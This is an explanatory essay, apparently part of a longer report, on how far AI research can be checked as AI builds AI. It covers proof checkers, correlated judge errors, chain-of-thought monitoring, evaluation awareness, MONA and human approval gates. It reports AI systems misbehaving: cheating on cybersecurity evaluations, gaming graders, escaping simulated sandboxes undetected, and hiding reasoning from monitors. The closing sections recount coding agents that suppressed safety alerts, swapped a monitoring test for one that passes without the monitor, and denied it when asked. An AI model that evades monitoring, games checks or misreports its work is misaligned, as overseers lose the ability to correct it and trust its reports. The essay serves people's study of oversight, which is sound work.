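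The amount of work to check is also growing. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, according to Raj. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reached a person.

People can still interrupt the process. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

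A narrower restriction in August had less effect on the overall pace. OpenAI required work on its new Astra model to move to more secure environments, and in the following week reinforcement learning on Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power. But teams shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Restricting one model may therefore slow work on that model far more than it slows research as a whole.

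### Could misalignment compound?

There is much less evidence that misalignment grows from one generation to the next. Anthropic says that rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control, but it gives no measurements of this.

For misalignment to compound, a model would have to pass on the fault, and the successor's training and tests would have to fail to remove enough of it. Suppose a model acts against its developers' intentions in one task out of 10,000. Let a be the factor by which the fault would grow in the next generation if nobody corrected it, and c the share that training and testing remove. Then

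new rate = a × (1 − c) × old rate

If a = 2 and nothing corrects the fault, it affects about 10% of tasks after ten generations. If training and tests remove 60% of it each generation (c = 60%), the multiplier is 0.8, and the fault affects about one task in 93,000 after the same period. With a = 2, the fault grows whenever c is below 50%. This is only an illustration, since a real fault might change in kind as well as in frequency.

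A fault in a model could reach its successor through the training data the model writes, the rewards it gives, the code it contributes or the experimental results it reports. The fault might also come from an attacker. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI agents doing research have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later systems.

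Existing evidence covers separate parts of this chain. OpenAI's goblin habit became more common from one real model to the next, so *a* can exceed 1 for a harmless trait. Subliminal learning shows that traits can pass through innocent-looking data, but the effect is much weaker when the successor starts from different weights. The compromised infrastructure at OpenAI shows that agents can gain access to the systems where companies train later models, though OpenAI does not report that the agents changed a later model.

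None of these cases shows a harmful goal surviving training and growing over several generations, but they make it unwise to assume that *a* is close to zero.

The size of c depends on whether the checks keep working as models improve. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and can complete some complex tasks without writing any. In the example above, a fall in c from 60% to 40% would raise the multiplier from 0.8 to 1.2. A fault that had been dying out for several generations would then start to grow, even though models were no more likely to pass it on.

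AI could also help raise c. Pachocki argues that smarter models may be needed to build defences. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research at Anthropic, compared with 6% of the computing power for its AI research overall. If this work produces better tests or training methods, each generation could be more reliable than the last. But the agents in Anthropic's supervision project were doing safety research, and their near-perfect result did not transfer cleanly to larger models. A company that relied on the score alone would have overestimated its safety methods.

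Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The exception lets the company use its best model on safety problems immediately, but it would also give a misaligned model early access to the work meant to detect misalignment.

### Forecasts and disagreements

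Bentley dismisses as nonsense the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. Bentley points out that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades, and that the research needed to create a more powerful successor is much harder. This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from small experiments. Live Science describes one in which a system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds improving a model with 30 billion weights and achieved only a modest gain. But Bentley's argument is about AI that works without people, so it doesn't conflict with METR's finding that AI is speeding up research that people still direct.

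Other sceptics doubt how the companies interpret their own figures. Scientific American reports that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, responded to Anthropic's June report by accusing the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no particular cause for concern and thought progress might or might not speed up. METR's later estimate makes a speed-up harder to dismiss, though it comes from one company and most of its key evidence is still secret.

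In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, told Transformer that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks on their own, and that automating all AI research would be vastly harder. Models have since improved enough to make the first claim outdated, but the second may still hold because people still do the work that AI does least well.

Progress has been faster than some forecasters expected. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This extrapolation rests on about a year of faster progress at one company and assumes that AI will soon learn to choose research directions as well as carry them out. Elon Musk predicted in March that xAI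 would fully automate the improvement of its models by 2027 at the latest.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Mint that making AI research fully autonomous is probably the worst idea in human history. He stresses that the research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Misalignment could be dangerous even without that acceleration. A model that has learned to game its grader could do the same while helping to build its successor, and developers who judged the successor by its scores would see only an improvement.

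## Checks by software tools and by other models

How easily a model can game its grader depends on the type of grader. A model's argument cannot change the result of a multiplication on a calculator, but a confident argument might well lead another model to accept a wrong result.

An automated check can lose its independence by sharing the system's blind spots or by relying on evidence that the system supplies. The table lists common checks roughly from most to least independent.

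| Check | What decides the verdict | How the system can still affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or compiler | Fixed rules | By writing the formal statement or specification itself |
| Software tests written by people | The program's output on chosen inputs | By fitting the program to those inputs |
| A model from another developer | That model's judgement | By making mistakes that both models share |
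| A copy of the same model | The same weights | By making almost any mistake it is prone to |
| A monitor that reads the system's chain of thought | What the system wrote about its own plans | By leaving something out |

### Compilers, tests and proof checkers

A compiler turns code people can read into instructions a computer can run. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, for instance by multiplying a number by a name, but a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing.

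A software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one, so it covers only that input. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests have about a 10% chance of finding it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests.

A proof checker can verify a claim about every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever test. For example, it can check a proof that a sorting program works for every list. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a proof is a series of steps in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a fixed rule.

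Proof checkers remain reliable as models improve because their rules don't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks. A stronger model may find more valid proofs, but the checker still rejects its invalid steps. Human and AI reviewers are easier to fool, because a stronger model can also write more convincing mistakes. The main exception is a bug in the checker. A capable model rewarded for anything the checker accepts is more likely to find one, which is a good reason to keep the checker's kernel small.

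He and colleagues draw a related distinction between intrinsic and external rewards. Intrinsic rewards include majority votes and the other self-derived rewards that led to collapse, while external rewards come from something outside the model's internal state. For example, software can hide the next passage of a document and score the model's prediction of it. This reward is external because training can't change what the passage contains. Problems with easily checked answers can also supply external rewards, but they provide an external check in the stricter sense only if something other than the model checks the answers.

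A checker that tests every step can also stop errors from accumulating over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 99.9% of the time, and the proof has 10,000 steps. Without a checker, the chance of a flawless proof is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries again, the model needs about 10,010 attempts at steps in total. Real proofs are harder because a valid step can lead nowhere, but a dead end only wastes time and leaves no error in the finished proof.

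AI has now proved major theorems that software can check in this way. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a formal version for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Human reviewers can't judge such a construction by comparing it with familiar ones, but Lean checks it by the same rules as any other proof, however many rounds of its own reasoning the model used to find it.

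### What a valid proof can leave open

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether the statement means what people intended.

A formal statement can differ in small ways from the theorem it is meant to express. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for natural numbers, because with a = 3 and b = 5 the left side is 5. Someone who copies a textbook formula without noticing this could produce a valid proof of a different theorem.

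A proof can also rest on faulty assumptions. Suppose engineers want a proof that a controller keeps the pressure in a tank below a safe limit, but two of their assumptions about the tank accidentally contradict each other. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that even a dangerous controller is safe. Rewarding a model for accepted proofs does not train it to report the contradiction.

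In mathematics, people can guard against these problems by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. They cannot do this to check whether an agent did what its user really wanted, because nobody can write that down as a formal statement.

Software tests are easier to game, and models differ greatly in how often they do so. The AI security company Gray Swan measured how often current models seek a higher score without completing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 0.8% figure is based on only 25 test scenarios.

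The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each and caught all five trying to cheat. Some looked up answers online, and some probed the evaluation software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones. AISI takes this as a sign that training and alignment matter more than capability. It treats its cheating rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

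### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Much of what AI systems produce can't be checked with a compiler or an answer key, so developers use other models to judge it. Adding a second reviewer can catch faults that the first one misses, but it helps less when both tend to miss the same faults.

Suppose each reviewer misses a share p of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

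p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the first reviewer misses 100. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, while the correlated one would catch only 45.

Two independent reviewers would agree on 82% of faults, either both catching or both missing them, and the correlated pair would agree on 91%. A company that took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore choose the correlated pair, which lets through more than five times as many faults.

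### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because two good models will both be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is incorrect.

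Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company to grade the others, with its own answers as the answer key. Such a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own, so it overrates weaker models, especially related ones. It also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it rejects their right answers to questions it gets wrong. A company that used such a judge to assess a better successor could mistake an improvement for a fault.

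Judges can favour similar models even when they mark freely written answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which nine judges marked answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

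Goel and colleagues found that a judge model tended to give higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since a good model and a good judge will often agree because both are right. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so this problem may grow.

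Larger panels of judges add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information:

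effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of ρ = 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose, but difficulty explained only a small part of the gap on this set.

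Two later papers found the same pattern with other panels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had more similar errors than an average pair of different models, but changing the model family, prompt or seed did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 judges provided the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even if most of its votes are redundant.

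*SynthAVE* also measured the benefit of choosing judges from different model families. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, these correlations imply that both would miss 5.8% of faults if they came from the same family and 4.1% if they came from different families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. On these figures, using a reviewer from another family removes only about a third of the excess over 1%, though the correlations may be different for reviewing code than for labelling products.

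### When a model reviews code at the company that built it

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the codebase before it can be merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot website.

These bugs had already got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them is a real gain. The result does not show how many harmless changes the reviewer would have wrongly flagged, and it may not predict how well the reviewer will do in future. Anthropic presents the finding as Claude catching mistakes that its engineers missed. However, Claude now writes most of the company's code, and a Claude reviewer may be more likely to miss faults in code that another copy of Claude wrote.

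In a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026, AISI's leaders warned that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, according to Inc. Russia. Errors that these systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. The leaders acknowledged that their forecasts are uncertain and that many of the figures come from AI developers.

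### Reading the chain of thought

A reviewer that sees only an agent's actions has to guess why it took them. Reading the agent's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) concluded that monitoring the written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The monitor is usually another model, so it can miss the same problems the agent misses.

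A model's chain of thought can be informative even though the model writes it. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's Pachocki (2026), considers a model trained with rewards for the outcome of its reasoning but no supervision of the reasoning itself. The model gains nothing directly by hiding a bad intention in its chain of thought, because training doesn't score that text.

Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that it will return a stored answer instead of solving the problem, and then does so. Penalising the action in training discourages it, but if training penalises the sentence instead, the easiest change is to stop writing the sentence. The behaviour then continues, and a monitor reading the chain of thought no longer sees evidence of it. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought. It has also said it will publish monitoring results for new reasoning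 models. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, partly to avoid this pressure.

A monitor will miss some misbehaviour even under good conditions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends the method as promising but warns that it will not catch everything. In AISI's cheating tests, some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step that broke the rules.

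### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

Pachocki says OpenAI can rely less on chain-of-thought monitoring than before, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and at doing without it. Another reason he gives is that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so the line between supervised and unsupervised text is less clear.

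AISI's December 2026 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier models solved problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can solve harder problems without written working needs to write down fewer of its plans.

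Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to. Developers have reported the same overall trend. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

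If an agent's reasoning stops being informative, monitors can still watch its actions. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, calls this a floor for oversight that is not sufficient by itself. Monitoring actions works best when it is obvious that an action is harmful.

The December report tested this floor by having models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every attempt that required the most complex actions.

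Written reasoning still has some use. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own work and weaken internal monitoring, but 凤凰网科技 reports that their chains of thought remained transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

For the May report, AISI drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than 20 ways in which oversight could degrade. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists some questions on which experts disagree. One is whether developers will replace written reasoning with reasoning that stays entirely inside the model, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence. Another is whether watching and blocking actions will be enough to prevent harm. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity directly, but in the May report AISI considers the more advanced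 techniques too immature for most safety-critical uses.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers also test a model's behaviour before releasing it. These tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way after release. If it behaves better whenever it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it, and doing so would be harmless if the model acted the same way regardless. But any effect on its behavior is hard to measure, because only 4% of the runs are left for comparison.

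Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure based on the model's internal activity, which counted a transcript only if awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that counted was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

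*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* summarises an experiment that measured the effect in older OpenAI reasoning models by editing their chains of thought. Removing signs that the model suspected a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If a similar difference exists in newer models, an ordinary safety test could miss almost half of their covert rule-breaking.

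In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks developers may also underestimate how often models recognise tests, and that it is working on more realistic ones. Anthropic also warns that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, so a low score could be falsely reassuring.

### Does the judge have to be outside the system?

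Some philosophers and governance researchers argue that a system can't oversee itself, however good its judgement is. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues by analogy that a football team officiating its own match isn't refereeing, because a referee's authority can't come from one of the teams, and that drivers who issue their own licences aren't licensed. Sawaf concludes that the function that judges an AI system must be separate from the one that does its reasoning. This judging function would still be connected to the system while it runs, so that it can monitor the system's activity, and outsiders could inspect the function's decisions.

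DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to find real faults in its own proofs, which shows that a system can judge its own work well, at least in a field where right and wrong are clear. Sawaf's argument, however, is more about authority than accuracy. Even an accurate system can't serve as its own independent check, because nobody could overrule it after a wrong judgment. DeepSeekMath-V2 also relied on outside judges, since it learned partly from human experts' scores.

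A proof checker such as Lean gives the same result on the model's own machine as on any other, provided the model can't alter the checker. This weakens Sawaf's objection to oversight that runs on the same computers as the system it oversees. A reviewer model from another company might run on separate computers and still miss many of the faults that the system itself misses. Oversight depends on whether the system can influence or ignore the result, and physical separation helps only if it prevents one of these.

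A system that assesses its own actions can still ignore its conclusions. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's cheating tests, some models reasoned about whether an action would count as cheating and then cheated anyway.

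## Human approval of AI actions and changes

An approval gate stops the process until an authorised person lets it continue, so in principle a system can't ignore it the way it can ignore a reviewer's opinion. In practice, people approve almost every request, and agents sometimes decide they don't need to ask.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent decides to delete a folder of old backups. Deletions need approval, so a program between the agent and the server intercepts the command and sends an engineer a request for approval.

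The approval rule determines which actions the engineer is asked about. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A rule that covers only deletions interrupts people far less, but the agent could then destroy the backups without asking, by overwriting them instead of deleting them.

A request that shows only the command and the agent's explanation, such as "removing obsolete backups", gives the engineer little to judge. A better request lists the files, when they were last used and whether another copy exists, with those facts taken from the server instead of the agent.

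An engineer reviewing an agent's command may be able to refuse only that command, or may be able to end the whole task. The difference matters if the agent can keep trying. A reviewer who wrongly approves 10% of bad requests has a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten variations on the same bad idea.

If nobody answers an approval request, the agent can either wait or carry on. If the gate lets it carry on after an hour, silence counts as approval, so the gate gives no protection while the engineer is asleep.

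### Approving actions, approving plans, sampling and halting

A person can also step in at other points.

| Form of control | What the person decides | What can get past |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether one command or change goes ahead | Harm spread over many steps that each look harmless |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the general approach is right | Whatever the agent improvises when the plan fails |
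| Sampling afterwards | Whether some of the finished work was acceptable | One-off mistakes outside the sample, and harm that nobody can undo |
| Power to halt | Whether a running process continues | Anything that happens before someone notices |

People seem to think harder about plans than about single commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests to run something. Part of that difference must be because a plan gives people more to disagree with. But a plan can't cover everything. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before an automated check blocked it. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would not have approved publishing it.

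Reviewing a random sample of an AI agent's actions is likely to catch a harmful action the agent repeats often, but it can easily miss a rare one, even if it is disastrous. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person checks a random 5% of them, a single harmful action has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If the agent has done the same harmful thing 60 times, the chance of finding at least one instance is about 95%.

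The effectiveness of a power to halt an AI agent depends on how quickly people can use it. OpenAI monitors its more capable models during training and testing that involve tools, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in its monitoring system. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both periods run in full, the agent can keep acting for an hour after the activity first appears in the system.

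### Approval as a training signal

The same idea can shape what a model learns in the first place. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for the rewards that come after it, so a model can learn to take an odd-looking step now because it pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the reward for each step is

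reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome. The model can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded for passing its own tests. With invented numbers, the model gets 0.9 for writing correct tests, whether they are thorough or very easy. It then gets 0.6 for the program if the tests are thorough, because they are hard to pass, and 1 if they are easy. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only by its own score, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer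 easy tests, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests, earned high rewards and produced programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but produced better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

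In another experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewrite. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's debts reassuringly and an English applicant's with concern, and the monitor did not flag this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its results.

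In the third test, a simple simulated agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

The way the overseer formed an opinion mattered a great deal. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signalling came back. Approval that depends on results gives the model a reason to influence those results by any available means. Noisy approval was less of a problem. In the camera task, the agent could still do well with quite inaccurate approval, although it sometimes had to plan a few steps ahead.

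MONA lowers performance almost by definition, since ordinary training optimizes total reward and MONA doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. A system that learned only from moves that experts approved in advance would probably never have found it. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

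The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model could write a program that just looks up the expected answers, or tell the overseer what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, so the safeguard depends on how accurately people judge.

### What happens when people review machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and to overlook problems it doesn't point out. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to events, those using it missed more of them than people without it. They also followed some of its wrong advice, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted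 it.

Governments have mostly assumed that reviewers do better than this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions and found little reason to think that people can provide that oversight. The policies can also make matters worse, because a human signature helps an agency justify an algorithm that it should not use at all. Hindi (2025) quoted Green as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

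Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well users review requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To judge the quality of review, we would need to know whether users refuse the dangerous requests.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

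The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it ran the study in support of a decision to replace most manual approvals with the automated check. Still, the result would have to be very wrong for this kind of approval to be a strong safeguard. The drop over long sessions also fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

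Many users had stopped approving each command themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in effect allows almost any action, including deleting files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### When there are more changes than reviewers can read

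Even careful reviewers have limited time. Suppose a team reviews 40 code changes a day at ten minutes each, which takes six hours and 40 minutes. The company then adopts coding agents, and the team starts receiving 320 changes a day. In the same time, it can either spend 75 seconds on each change or keep to ten minutes and fall 280 changes further behind every day. After one working week, the backlog would be 1,400 changes, which would take seven more weeks to clear even if nothing new arrived.

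Anthropic has described roughly this position. By June, its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint. The company had already said so in a March post, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. Its customers reported the same problem, with many changes skimmed rather than read properly. ITPro adds that mistakes in AI-written code can be harder to spot because the code looks right.

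Changes to Anthropic's main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* (2026). Reviewing 30,000 changes a day at ten minutes each would take 625 people working eight hours a day.

Anthropic responded, at least for Claude Code, by no longer trying to have a person read everything. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (changes someone has to undo). Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share reverted fell by over 40%. This is good evidence that the team is catching ordinary bugs, but weaker evidence about faults nobody notices, such as a missing safety alert, because people only revert a change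 once they know something is wrong with it.

Reviewing code used to be one way a team learned how its software worked, and these figures don't measure the loss of that knowledge. Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. A reviewer without that picture can still judge whether a change matches its description, but will find it harder to judge what else the change might affect.

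### Agents that decided they already had permission

An approval requirement can also fail because the agent concludes that it doesn't apply. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which coding agents weakened safety monitoring during routine work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent to collect staff feedback from Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post anything while searching. When a safety monitor later stalled, the agent considered whether that instruction also ruled out automatic safety alerts. It decided that the instruction didn't, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but its warnings no longer reached anyone. The agent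 told the researcher that it had sent no messages, which was true but didn't reveal that the alerts had been suppressed.

In the second, a user asked an agent to rebuild part of a program to match a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the agent passed the job on, it softened this instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference version, and both agents then took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that checked for monitoring with one that checked for its absence, so anyone relying on the test results would have seen a pass. When the user asked directly whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

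OpenAI said its agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" its internal monitoring system, although nobody had given that permission (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). An approval rule that the agent itself interprets works only as well as the agent interprets it. In the second case, the rule stopped working simply because one agent passed it to another.

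Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the agents had changed monitoring in the code they were editing, not switched off the monitoring of themselves, according to the news site Arab48. Williams said that switching off their own monitoring would be much harder, and that OpenAI had not yet seen a model remove monitoring while stating an intention to work against human goals. But OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent, while still monitored itself, launched a new process that was not monitored.

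*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behavior. One possibility is what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents persisted too long in trying to finish the job. The other is that the models have some tendency to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to do so. In either case, the people responsible lost the same information. OpenAI plans to test these explanations by giving models matched tasks, rerunning their decisions from the same point and examining their internal activity.

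### Relying on the model's account

The user in the second case asked, as a conscientious reviewer might, but the answer came from the system under review. A reviewer who knows an agent's work only through the agent's own reports is partly inside the loop, because the agent's output determines the reviewer's decision, which then becomes the agent's next input.

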